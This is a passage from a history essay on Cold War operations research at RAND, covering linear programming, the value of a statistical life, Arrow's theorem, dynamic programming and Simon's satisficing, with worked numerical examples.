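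Dantzig had at first rejected the idea because moving along the outside edges seemed unpromising, but it turned out to be very fast. By 1981 an ordinary mainframe could solve the problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs in about a second.

The calculation also gives each resource a price, measured in the extra tons that one more unit would allow. In the example, the price is 3 tons for a load of fuel and 1 ton for a crew. Multiplying the available amounts by these prices gives the total tonnage, 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220. Dantzig learned the theory behind these prices in October 1947, when von Neumann gave him an impromptu 90-minute lecture. Von Neumann had seen that planning problems of this type were probably equivalent to the two-player games in his book with Morgenstern. The prices depend on the planner's earlier decision to maximise tons, and calculation cannot determine what a ton is worth.

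Leonid Kantorovich had already proposed the same mathematics in the Soviet Union in 1939, without American military money. It was neglected there for ideological reasons, and Western researchers learned of it only about twenty years later. The Air Force supplied the problem and paid Dantzig's salary, and his group also got the Pentagon to fund the development of computers.

RAND also helped to spread linear programming. *Siting the New Economic Science* (Düppe and Weintraub, 2013) describes a contract that RAND made in January 1949 with the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute in Chicago. Under it, the economist Tjalling Koopmans brought together about 50 people that June to discuss linear programming and the theory of production. They included Dantzig, the economist Kenneth Arrow and Herbert Simon, later a founder of AI. Düppe and Weintraub nevertheless find histories of post-war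 economics that focus on the military "too often thin and unconvincing", and the participants in Chicago had no plan to remake economics. Commercial uses of linear programming, starting with petrol blending, soon overtook the military ones.

### Dantzig's diets

The first large test of the simplex method was to find the cheapest nutritious diet. During the war the Army had wanted a cheap diet that would keep a soldier healthy, and the economist George Stigler had worked on the same problem. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data for the test in the autumn of 1947. The unknowns were the amounts of 77 foods, nine equations represented the nutritional requirements, and the objective was to minimise the annual cost. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year at 1939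 prices. Stigler, who had no method for finding the true minimum, had reached $39.93 by shrewd approximation.

The clerks saved 24 cents, but they had found the actual minimum, which Stigler could not claim to have done. According to Kun's (2026) review of *The Irrational Decision*, a history of mathematical rationality by the computer scientist Ben Recht, Recht says the 120 days also gave advocates of digital computers a figure for how long such calculations took by hand.

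In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to RAND, where he tried the method on himself after his doctor told him to lose weight. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. He wasn't trying to save money, so instead of minimising cost he maximised the feeling of being full, since dieters are always hungry. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. RAND's IBM 701 computer worked through more than 500 foods. The resulting diet was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data listed as containing no water.

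Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food. The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. He dissolved four in a cup of hot water, spat it out, and set a limit of three. Later diets included two pounds of bran and, after he limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then put him on a diet she devised using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Each of these diets correctly solved the problem Dantzig had set. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements included no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The computer had only the limits Dantzig remembered to enter. He could correct his mistakes easily because he had to eat the results, but someone planning a nuclear war has no such check.

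### Four hundred thousand ways to bomb the Soviet Union

RAND had ambitions well beyond supply schedules. Warren Weaver, who had run the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel, wanted a general measure of "military worth" by which to compare weapons, tactics and strategies. Edwin Paxson, one of his former staff, had already worked with von Neumann on a model of a duel between a submarine and a destroyer, with tons of shipping as the payoff. At RAND he took on strategic bombing. (Paxson also suggested to a colleague, the mathematician Richard Bellman, that he study decisions made in stages.)

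The Air Force gave RAND a good deal of freedom. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a book of anniversary essays, lists among the founding principles that RAND should choose its own subjects as far as possible and that its work should be protected from Air Force doctrine. For the bombing study, however, Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, reports that shortly after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union.

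Paxson's group treated this as constrained optimisation. They looked for the mix of bombers and bombs that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and a fixed amount of fissile material for the bombs. They used hundreds of equations and simulated air battles to compare more than 400,000 configurations. They finished in 1950 and recommended overwhelming the Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. They expected many of the planes to be shot down, but enough to get through.

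The objective function gave no weight to the lives of the crews. According to Banzhaf, this was because the analysts saw no way to quantify them. He mentions in a footnote, however, that the study had three alternative models, which minimised dollars spent, tons of aircraft lost or lives lost per unit of damage. He doesn't say what those models recommended.

An invented example shows how the choice of objective could change which fleet an analyst picks, even when the physics and the budget are fixed. Suppose a propeller fleet would destroy 100 targets and lose 400 men, while a jet fleet would destroy 90 targets and lose 100 men. An analyst who counts only targets picks the propeller fleet. One who minimises lives lost per target picks the jets, which lose about 1.1 men per target rather than 4. One who subtracts some fraction of a target for each man lost picks the jets if that fraction is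 above 1/30, because the propeller fleet destroys 10 more targets but loses 300 more men.

The Air Force hated the study. Many senior officers were former pilots, and they were offended that it gave aircrews' lives zero value. They also wanted turbojets, which the study had rejected. On technical grounds, they objected that Paxson's group had assumed a single strike, so a crew that survived was of no further use in the model, and had based all the bombers in North America, although the real plans used forward bases for refuelling. The group's models of air combat also predicted kill rates of 60%, when experience in the Second World War suggested about 2%.

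The civilian analysts had left the crews out of the objective, and their military patron insisted that crews should count. This may have been self-interested, since the crews' lives were a good argument for an aircraft the generals already wanted, but Banzhaf treats the generals as sincerely offended, and the two motives can coexist. The patron's insistence on counting the crews does not fit the assumption that military funding pushed human values out of the mathematics.

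Damage to the Soviet Union was either the quantity to be maximised or, in the alternative models, the unit for measuring success. In Banzhaf's account, nobody at RAND or in the Air Force asked how much weight to give the people being bombed.

Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, also calls the study a debacle, but says that it ignored how little fissile material the United States had, whereas Banzhaf describes a fixed limit on fissile material. Hounshell gives more attention to what RAND's staff called the "specification problem", the wider difficulty of saying exactly what they were optimising and what they ought to be optimising. RAND rushed out a narrower follow-up study. Edward Barlow, who led the next large project, on air defence, cut its proposal from about 100 pages to 16 and warned that systems analysts tend to leave out whatever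 they can't yet measure. When that project failed too, RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare.

### The price of a pilot

RAND's economists saw an opening. In a memorandum of June 1950, Jack Hirshleifer argued that Paxson had run into missing prices. A firm can maximise profit because its sales and its costs are both in dollars. A bombing planner has no market price for damage to the enemy or for the lives of his own men. (Hirshleifer also objected to the fixed limit on fissile material. Over several years money could buy more of it, and with the limit in place a large budget had little to go on except decoys.)

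He suggested valuing a man's life by what the planners would give up to save him. Training a replacement might cost $10,000. If the planners would rather lose $15,000 worth of equipment than lose the man, they value his life at more than the cost of training a replacement. The figure to use, "cold-blooded as it may sound", is the most they would sacrifice to save him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences in a similar way, but here the planners' preferences determine the value of someone else's life.

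A few months later Hirshleifer and five colleagues, including Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, proposed a way to postpone the question. Suppose that four plans would destroy the same targets:

| Plan | Cost | Expected aircrew deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.0 billion | 600 |
| B | $1.2 billion | 400 |
| C | $1.5 billion | 450 |
| D | $1.6 billion | 300 |

Nobody should choose C, because B costs less and loses fewer men. The other three make up what economists call the efficient frontier, where the planner can save more lives only by spending more. An analyst can rule out C without putting a price on a life, and can then leave the choice among the other three to the generals.

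But the choice implies a dollar value for a life. A general who picks B over A spends an extra $200 million to save 200 men, or $1 million each. By refusing D, he declines to spend another $400 million to save 100 men, or $4 million each. The implied value is therefore between $1 million and $4 million. The six economists wanted to learn such figures early so that designers could include them in the calculation, but they doubted this would be possible for bombers.

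Hitch later became more cautious. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), he and Roland McKean argued that court awards, lost earnings and past decisions might help with particular problems, but that none gave a generally valid value of human life. They preferred to show decision-makers only the frontier. Their book became the manual for budgeting in Robert McNamara's Pentagon, where Hitch was comptroller.

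The two positions differ over whether a general's preferences satisfy the completeness axiom. If he has a settled rate of exchange between lives and dollars, the analyst loses nothing by asking for it and automating the rest. But a figure from an earlier decision may misrepresent him if he works out what he thinks only when he sees the actual plans. Either way, the figure can't improve his values, because it only summarises his past choices.

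Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, made the next attempt in his doctoral thesis at Harvard on the value of saving lives. One of his supervisors was Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who had spent 1958–59 at RAND with Hitch as his host. Carlson inferred the value of a life from Air Force decisions. The Air Force manual told pilots when to eject from a damaged aircraft and when to try to land it. Following it meant losing more aircraft to save pilots, which implied a value of $270,000 or more per pilot. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber was estimated to cost $80 million to design. Allowing for overruns and upkeep, and assuming one to three lives saved a year, Carlson put the implied value at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million per life. He noted that Air Force decision-makers such as General Curtis LeMay were often former pilots who identified with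 the men concerned, and that the spending may also have been good for morale.

Carlson also considered hazardous-duty pay. Pilots accepted an additional 2.3 to 4.6 chances in a thousand of dying each year for $2,280. Dividing the pay by the risk gives between $491,000 and $983,000 per life, but Carlson didn't do the division. Banzhaf thinks this was because the decision-maker was now an individual weighing a risk, not an agency considering the number of deaths among many pilots.

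Schelling combined the two in his essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968). He set aside the worth of a human life as too "awesome" a subject and asked instead what reducing the probability of death was worth. He then asked, "Worth to whom?", and his answer was the people who might die.

Suppose that cleaner air in a city of one million people would lower each resident's risk of death by one in 500,000. On average it would save two lives, though nobody can know whose. If each resident would pay $10 for the reduction, the city would pay $10 million, or $5 million for each "statistical life". In general:

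value of a statistical life = what a person would pay for a small reduction in risk ÷ the size of the reduction.

Government agencies around the world now use the value of a statistical life to decide whether safer roads or cleaner air are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million in 2014, according to Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014).

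Banzhaf concludes that political pressure from the Air Force forced economists to face the problem. His evidence is strong for 1950 and thinner for the 1960s. Schelling recalled that the thesis topic was Carlson's idea, and Banzhaf can't tell whether it came from RAND or from Carlson's flying career. Either origin would tie the topic to the Air Force, but Schelling's most important change did not suit a military hierarchy. He based the valuation of casualties on the preferences of the people at risk instead of the commander's, which LeMay would not have done.

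Adding up what people would pay for safety gives the rich more weight, because they can pay more, unless someone adjusts the sum. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried assigning a lower value to older people's lives because they had fewer years left. It backed down after an outcry that Congress took up. As in 1950, outsiders rejected a weight that the analysts had thought reasonable.

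### Does a country have a utility function?

Kenneth Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at RAND while looking for a dissertation topic. In a recollection quoted by Hounshell, Arrow said that Olaf Helmer, a philosopher by training who worked there, was bothered by how RAND wanted to use game theory. It wanted to treat the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe as players, but players have utility functions and countries are not people, so "in what sense do they have utility functions?" Arrow replied that this was not a problem, as the economist Abram Bergson had already written about that kind of question. Helmer asked Arrow to write an explanation.

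Arrow finished *Social Choice and Individual Values* as a RAND memorandum in July 1949, and it became his dissertation and a book in 1951. By then his explanation had become a proof that the obvious ways of answering Helmer do not work.

The trouble is easy to see with three officials and three weapons:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Missiles | Bombers | Submarines |
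| Official 2 | Bombers | Submarines | Missiles |
| Official 3 | Submarines | Missiles | Bombers |

If the three officials vote on two weapons at a time, missiles beat bombers by two votes to one, with the support of officials 1 and 3. Bombers beat submarines, with the support of officials 1 and 2. By transitivity missiles should beat submarines, but officials 2 and 3 both prefer submarines. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each official's are consistent. A utility function for the group would need u(missiles) > u(bombers) > u(submarines) > u(missiles), which no numbers satisfy. If the officials vote on two weapons and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chairman can get any result he likes by choosing which weapon to hold back.

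The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid them. He considered every rule that turns the rankings of a finite number of people, over three or more options, into a ranking for the group. In the version he gave in the second edition of 1963, the conditions are these:

- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
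- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on where they place other options. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

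Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five.

A short version of the proof uses the officials' cycle. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The third condition makes the whole group decisive. The conditions other than the one about dictators also imply that if a set gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else opposes it, that set is decisive for every pair.

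Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts, P and Q. Suppose that the members of P rank the options x, y, z, the members of Q rank them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y. Everyone in P and Q prefers y to z, so the group does too. If the group also prefers y to x, then Q is decisive, because only its members have that preference. If it does not, then x is at least as good as y, because the group's ranking is complete. Since y is better than z, the group prefers x to z by transitivity. Only the members of P prefer x to z, so P is decisive. In either case a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves one person, who is a dictator.

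Every way out has a drawback. One is to give up the fourth condition. Suppose the officials award 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and none to a third. The totals can never form a cycle. But if three of five officials rank missiles first, bombers second and submarines third, and the other two rank bombers first, submarines second and missiles third, bombers win by 7 points to 6 over missiles. If those two officials then move submarines to last place, missiles beat bombers by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about missiles and bombers.

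Another is to restrict the second condition. Majority voting among an odd number of people will not produce a cycle if the options lie on a scale, such as the size of the defence budget, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Some budget debates may fit that description, but a planner can't require people to have such preferences.

The planner could instead add up people's utilities rather than use their rankings. That requires a common scale for different people's satisfaction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had found no basis for one. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that without a way to compare utilities between people, Arrow's result still holds even when each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are known. Schelling used dollars as the common scale when valuing statistical lives, and developers of AI systems similarly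 assume a common scale when they average the scores of human raters who disagree.

RAND gave Arrow his question and a place to work on it in the summer. The patron's interests are hard to see in his answer, which undermined the assumption of RAND's own game theorists that a country could be treated as a single player. They still went on modelling the United States and the Soviet Union as two players. Hitch eventually called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes, but Hounshell attributes this to the difficulty of formalising games with many moves and players who learn, and doesn't mention Arrow's theorem. Others at RAND avoided the assumption by having people play the governments in political war games.

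Dantzig's planners had a related difficulty. In 1981 Dantzig had stressed that nobody could do the arithmetic, but in a 1983 version of his reminiscences he wrote that real-world planning tends to be ad hoc because of the many special-interest groups involved. The simplex method solved the problem of arithmetic but not that of competing interests. Recht, in Kun's summary, would use optimisation only where the objective is clear, measurable and stable, and where the people concerned agree that it is good enough. Stigler's diet came close to meeting that standard, but Paxson's study did not, and the people who had commissioned it refused to accept its objective.

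## Dynamic programming and decisions made in stages

Dantzig's method produces a complete schedule in advance, but someone running a bombing campaign or a supply depot can do better by seeing how one decision turns out before making the next. Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, began to study such problems at RAND in the summer of 1949. His first summer job there was in 1948, according to INFORMS, the American society for operations research. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) reprints the account from Bellman's autobiography, in which he asked Paxson what RAND was interested in and took up the subject at his suggestion.

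Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" for his approach in the autumn of 1950 to hide the mathematics from the Air Force and Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense. According to Bellman, Wilson hated the word "research" so much that he turned red and violent on hearing it, and Bellman assumed he would react no better to "mathematical". "Programming" was the military's word for planning, and Bellman thought nobody could use "dynamic" as an insult.

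The dates in Bellman's story don't fit. Wilson became secretary of defense in January 1953, and in the autumn of 1950 the secretary was George Marshall. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, dates Bellman's first public paper on dynamic programming to June 1952, also before Wilson took office. Bellman (1957), in *Dynamic Programming*, gave a more ordinary reason for the name, that "multi-stage decision processes" was a "somewhat formidable set of terms". His autobiography came out in 1984, and he may have attached a later grievance to an earlier choice. He may still have been right to avoid the word "planning", which Americans associated with fascism and communism. Klein mentions that RAND's consultants sometimes used euphemisms for it.

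### Bombers as mining machines

The evidence is better for a different disguise, which hid the military use from the public. After the Air Force objected that Paxson's group had assumed a single strike, RAND turned in 1951 to campaigns of several strikes. Bellman worked on these campaigns, but in print he presented the problem as one about gold mining.

In the version that Bellman and Lehman, in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, analyse, someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate mining machine. Anaconda holds an amount x of gold and Bonanza holds y. If the owner uses the machine at Anaconda, there is a probability p₁ that it extracts a fraction r₁ of the gold there and survives. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. Bonanza has its own p₂ and r₂. The owner chooses a mine, sees whether the machine has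 survived, and chooses again. If f(x, y) is the most gold he can expect to get, then

f(x, y) = max { p₁[r₁x + f((1 − r₁)x, y)], p₂[r₂y + f(x, (1 − r₂)y)] }.

The value of each option is the gold the miner can expect from the next attempt plus the most he can expect from what is left. According to Klein, the machine stood for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, and the gold stood for damage to two targets.

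Suppose Anaconda holds 100 tons, and the machine has a 0.8 chance of extracting half of it. Bonanza holds 60 tons, and the machine has a 0.9 chance of extracting 40% of that. The owner should start with Bonanza, even though the first attempt there yields only 21.6 tons on average, compared with 40 at Anaconda. Going to Anaconda first and then Bonanza yields 40 + 0.8 × 21.6 = 57.28 tons on average, while the opposite order yields 21.6 + 0.9 × 40 = 57.6. The machine is equally likely to survive both attempts in either order, and the same amount of gold would then remain, so starting with Bonanza is better. Bellman's rule is to pick the mine with the higher ratio of expected gain to the chance of losing the machine, which is 40/0.2 = 200 for Anaconda and 21.6/0.1 = 216 for Bonanza.

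Bellman's equation accounts for a surviving bomber's ability to attack again, which answers the Air Force's objection. But it measures the loss of a bomber only by the damage the bomber would have done later, so it still gives the crew's lives no value of their own.

Bellman noticed that the easiest solution to find was a rule for what to do next, not a formula for the total. He came to call such a rule a policy. *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) shows how to approximate a policy directly. Klein argues that policies suited the Air Force, which cared more about how to do the most damage than about having a figure for the damage. The patron's objection changed the problem Bellman was given, and so influenced the content of his work. But the method also had other roots. In the summer of 1948, Kenneth Arrow and two colleagues at RAND had already restated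 Wald's sequential analysis as a calculation repeated at every stage, and Bellman acknowledged the influence of their work.

### The Navy's storerooms

The Navy had to make decisions of this kind about its supplies. *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) cites a 1953 estimate that the Navy kept records on more than three million different items. Its aviation supply office alone had 250,000, about twice as many as General Motors. In the summer of 1950 the Office of Naval Research brought Arrow and the economist Jacob Marschak to a logistics conference at RAND, where they worked with the mathematician Theodore Harris.

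In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) define rational policy as setting whatever the policymaker controls "so as to maximize the expected value of net utility", given the probabilities of everything else. They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in a footnote. This citation is firmer evidence that military-sponsored research spread the theorem itself than the agencies' enthusiasm for game theory is. They add in the footnote that the head of a sub-agency should maximise the utility of the organisation above it, which can send down a set of prices for this purpose. These prices are much like those in Dantzig's linear programs.

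Their ordering rule came from ordinary business practice. The storekeeper fixes two levels, s and S. When the stock falls to s or below, he orders enough to bring it back up to S, and otherwise he orders nothing. Each order costs K to handle, each unit costs c to store for one period, and running out carries a penalty A. Write l(y) for the expected loss in the current period when the stock is y, and y′ for the stock at the start of the next period. The total expected loss is then

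L(y) = l(y) + αE[L(y′)],

where E means the expected value and α is a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later losses less weight. The task is to choose s and S so that the total is as small as possible.

In one of their examples, demand averages one unit per period and follows an exponential distribution, so small orders are common and large ones rare. If K is 8, c is 1 and the penalty A is 100, their formula gives the lowest average cost per period when the storekeeper reorders once stock falls to 3 units and fills up to 7. If the penalty is 1,000 instead, he should reorder at 5.3 and fill up to 9.3.

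The penalty therefore matters a good deal, and a navy has no obvious way of measuring it. Arrow and colleagues assume that the organisation has "a general idea" of the damage a shortage would do, and they suggest checking the penalty by looking at the risk of shortage it implies. In a simple one-period model, a penalty 100 times the cost of buying and storing another unit implies accepting about a 0.3% chance of running out, while a penalty ten times that cost implies about 5%. An officer who can't put a price on a shortage may still be able to say which of those risks he would take.

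The three economists and mathematicians had found the best numbers for a familiar rule, but had not shown that the rule itself was best. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960, under a Navy contract at Stanford, that no other rule does better under fairly broad assumptions about costs. Arrow (2002), in *The genesis of ‘optimal inventory policy’*, calls the earlier paper's origins "rather simple", but warns that his memory is unclear and that he seems to have no records. In that paper, the three men thank Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who later helped found AI, for their criticism and discussion.

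### The Bellman equation

The mines and the storeroom are both examples of a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time in which the current state and action fix the chances of the next state and the reward. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as the possible levels of stock;
- a set of actions available in each state;
- the probability P(j | i, a) that action a in state i leads to state j;
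- the reward R(i, a) for taking action a in state i;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which the planner multiplies rewards for each period of delay.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a state, V(i), is the expected total of discounted rewards for someone who starts there and follows the best policy. It satisfies what is now known as the Bellman equation:

V(i) = maxₐ [R(i, a) + γ Σⱼ P(j | i, a)V(j)].

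Machine learning researchers later built methods of learning from reward on Bellman's equation. The equation relies on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If they were not, the planner could replace them with better ones and raise the total. When his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied that it wasn't even precise. He thought a good principle should guide the intuition.

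The principle lets a planner work backwards from the end. With one period left, she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With two left, she already knows what each state will be worth in the last period, so she can work out the best action now. She repeats this step for each earlier period.

Consider a machine that earns 10 per period while it is good, with a 0.2 chance each period of wearing out. A worn machine earns 4 and stays worn. Alternatively, the owner can spend a period and 5 in costs on repairing it, earn nothing in that period, and have a good machine in the next. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the values of a good machine and of each choice for a worn one, assuming the best decisions afterwards:

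| Periods left | Good machine | Worn: run it now | Worn: repair it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| No limit | 77.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 |

With three periods left, for example, repairing costs 5 and leaves a good machine with two periods to go, which gives −5 + 0.9 × 17.9 = 11.1. Running the worn machine gives 4 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 10.8. The owner should repair a worn machine when at least three periods remain. Over ten periods there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans for when to repair, but working backwards takes only ten comparisons.

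With no limit on the number of periods, the two values must satisfy

V(good) = 10 + 0.9[0.8V(good) + 0.2V(worn)]

V(worn) = −5 + 0.9V(good),

which gives about 77.1 and 64.4. An owner who never repairs gets 4 in every period once the machine is worn, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

The answer also depends on how heavily the owner discounts future income. With a discount factor of 0.6, a worn machine is worth 10 if she never repairs it and about 7.9 if she repairs it once, so she should not repair it. A business can take its discount factor from the interest rate, but Arrow and colleagues note that a non-profit agency would have to evaluate its own.

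### Coal and water in France

Pierre Massé, a hydroelectric engineer in the Pyrenees, had reasoned in the same way about ten years earlier. When France went to war with Germany in September 1939, coal became very scarce, and the managers of the electricity network had to decide each month how much water to release from their reservoirs. They could release water to save coal immediately, or keep it to save coal later, at the risk that the reservoir would overflow first.

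The decision was hardest at the end of summer. Klein explains that three autumns in four were wet, so a manager who kept the reservoir full would probably waste water, while one who drew it down risked a shortage if the autumn was dry. Massé's rule was to compare the coal saved by releasing a little more water now with the coal that water could be expected to save later. Suppose that releasing one more unit of water would save 1 ton today. If the manager keeps it, it will spill in a wet autumn but save 5 tons in a dry one. The expected saving from keeping it is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 tons, so he should not release it.

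To find the value of stored water in general, Massé assumed a value at some future date and worked back month by month. The further back he went, the less the assumption mattered. He devised the method in 1940 and published it in full in 1944. Arrow and colleagues added a note regretting that they had not known of his work. In 1957 Arrow named Massé and Wald as forerunners of dynamic programming and credited Bellman as the first to see how general the method was.

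Klein infers that the two groups arrived at similar mathematics because both worked for clients who had to allocate scarce resources over time, in war or in preparation for it, without market prices to guide them, and who needed a rule their staff could follow. She adds that the École Polytechnique, where Massé trained, and the French utilities mixed engineering, mathematics and economics much as RAND did.

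This supports the influence of war more than the influence of military patrons. Massé worked for an electricity network, without help from RAND or the Navy. His work shows that the mathematics did not need American military money. It also conflicts with a stronger claim in Klein's chapter on Bellman, that researchers developed this kind of optimisation only within the exchange between theory and military needs that Cold War funding supported.

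Even the argument that war led to the equation is incomplete, because neither example shows what would have happened without it. Reservoirs and storerooms need managing in peacetime too. Massé had worked in hydroelectric power since 1928, and businesses had used the two-level ordering rule for decades. Anyone who manages a stock under uncertainty faces the problem the equation describes, so someone might well have written the equation down without a war.

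The American patrons' contribution is clearer in the amount of work that followed. The Navy and Air Force paid for most of the American research on optimal inventories in the 1950s. In 1952 Bellman gave up a tenured position at Stanford, where he had hoped to work on number theory, for a full-time post at RAND. By 1956 RAND was presenting the method as suitable for allocating resources "both economic and military" (Bellman, *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles*). Massé took his own version into civilian government, as head of France's national planning commission from 1959 to 1966.

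### Known states and a fixed objective

In the passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman lists the assumptions behind the classical theory of control: that the planner understands cause and effect, knows the objective and how long the process will last, and can measure the relevant quantities as accurately as necessary. Introducing probabilities relaxes some of these assumptions. But when Bellman considered why mathematics had done so little to help with society's problems, he wrote that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise."

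A Markov decision process assumes that the planner knows the current state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman, who extended Bellman's work on control, stressed that many of the important variables inside a real system can't be observed directly. The owner of the machine, for example, may be unable to tell whether it has worn out. She can instead use the probability that it has worn out as the state. If she learns nothing in between, this probability is 0.2 after one period and 0.36 after two. Dynamic programming still works, but she now has to plan for a continuous range of probabilities instead of two conditions.

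The equation also requires a single quantity that adds up over time, which is a stronger requirement than those of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow a person to assign a utility to a whole history, and so to regard two hungry months in a row as much worse than two hungry months a year apart. A sum of monthly rewards can't express that unless the state includes whether last month was hungry. Adding such facts soon makes the computation much larger, since ten yes-or-no facts about the past turn every state into 1,024. Adding up rewards also requires a common scale for everything that matters within each month, which was the difficulty RAND had with bombers and their crews.

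Finally, the objective has to stay the same. The principle of optimality relies on the decision-maker later wanting what she now expects to want. Suppose the owner of the worn machine discounts as before, but also gives everything after the present period only half weight. Repairing now is worth −5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 77.1 = 29.7 to her. Running the machine now and repairing it next period is worth 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 64.4 = 33.0, so she waits. Next period she faces the same choice and waits again. She never repairs the machine, although she values never repairing it at only 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 22, less than repairing it at once.

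People may also change an objective for good reasons. In his later work, Massé switched from minimising coal use to minimising costs in general, because a measure that made sense during a wartime shortage was too narrow for peacetime investment. His equations could find the best policy for either objective, but he had to decide when to change it.

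## Satisficing and symbolic AI, funded by the same agencies

In 1953, a year after Bellman took his full-time post at RAND, RAND issued a short paper by Herbert Simon, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon taught administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and had been a RAND consultant since 1951. He asked how "organisms of limited computational ability" might choose sensibly without finding the best option (Simon 1953). In the version published in 1955, he thanked four people for discussions in the summer of 1952, including Norman Dalkey, who later cheerfully violated Savage's axioms in answering Ellsberg's questions. He also acknowledged a RAND consultancy for the first draft, an Office of Naval Research contract for the next stage, and a Ford Foundation grant to finish.

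The Air Force and the Navy therefore funded both the mathematics behind much of expected-utility maximisation and its main rival. The leading AI laboratories built on that rival approach for most of the field's first three decades. Together, these facts are the best evidence against the view that military funding pushed AI towards expected utility.

### Good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* challenges the idea of "economic man", who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in any truly complex situation. He allowed that the unconscious might do them better than the conscious mind.

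Simon's own model divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The boundary is the aspiration level, a term from psychology. Someone selling a house, for example, might set it at $15,000. The chooser examines the options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In 1957 Simon called the general idea bounded rationality, and used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough.

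The rule needs no probabilities. The planner's airlift will deliver 73 tons, and the convoy will deliver either 100 or 50. If the garrison needs 60 tons, the airlift is acceptable and the convoy is not, because it might deliver only 50. If the garrison needs 80, neither is acceptable. A planner who maximises expected utility would then send the convoy, which has an even chance of delivering enough. Simon's planner would look for a third plan or lower the aspiration level, but neither helps if there is no third plan and the garrison will starve on less than 80 tons.

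People seem to look for alternatives to the plans they are given. Simon gave students and friends a business problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could work out. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he offered, and tried to invent safer ones. Simon rightly called this "crude empiricism".

Chess shows how much calculation the rule can save. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. In two middle-game positions, he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied, and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

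The model also doesn't require completeness. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. A general could do the same with dollars and lives, but he might miss a better plan. Suppose he will accept any bombing plan that costs at most $1.5 billion and loses at most 500 men. Of the four plans that Hirshleifer's method compared, B and C both pass. If he looks at C first, he takes it, although B is cheaper and loses fewer men.

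### Ten quotes

Whether satisficing beats maximising depends on what it costs to look. Suppose a purchasing officer can ask ten suppliers for quotes. Each quote would save her firm $1,000, $2,000 or any other whole number of thousands up to $10,000, all equally likely. She can go back to an earlier supplier if nothing better turns up. The table gives her average results when quotes are free and when each costs $500 of staff time:

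| Rule | Average number of quotes | Average saving, quotes free | Average saving, quotes cost $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get all ten and take the best | 10 | $9,510 | $4,510 |
| Take the first of $7,000 or more | 2.5 | $8,480 | $7,240 |
| Take the first of $8,000 or more | 3.2 | $8,940 | $7,320 |

She should get all ten quotes if they are free, but if each costs $500, getting all ten is by far the worst of the three rules.

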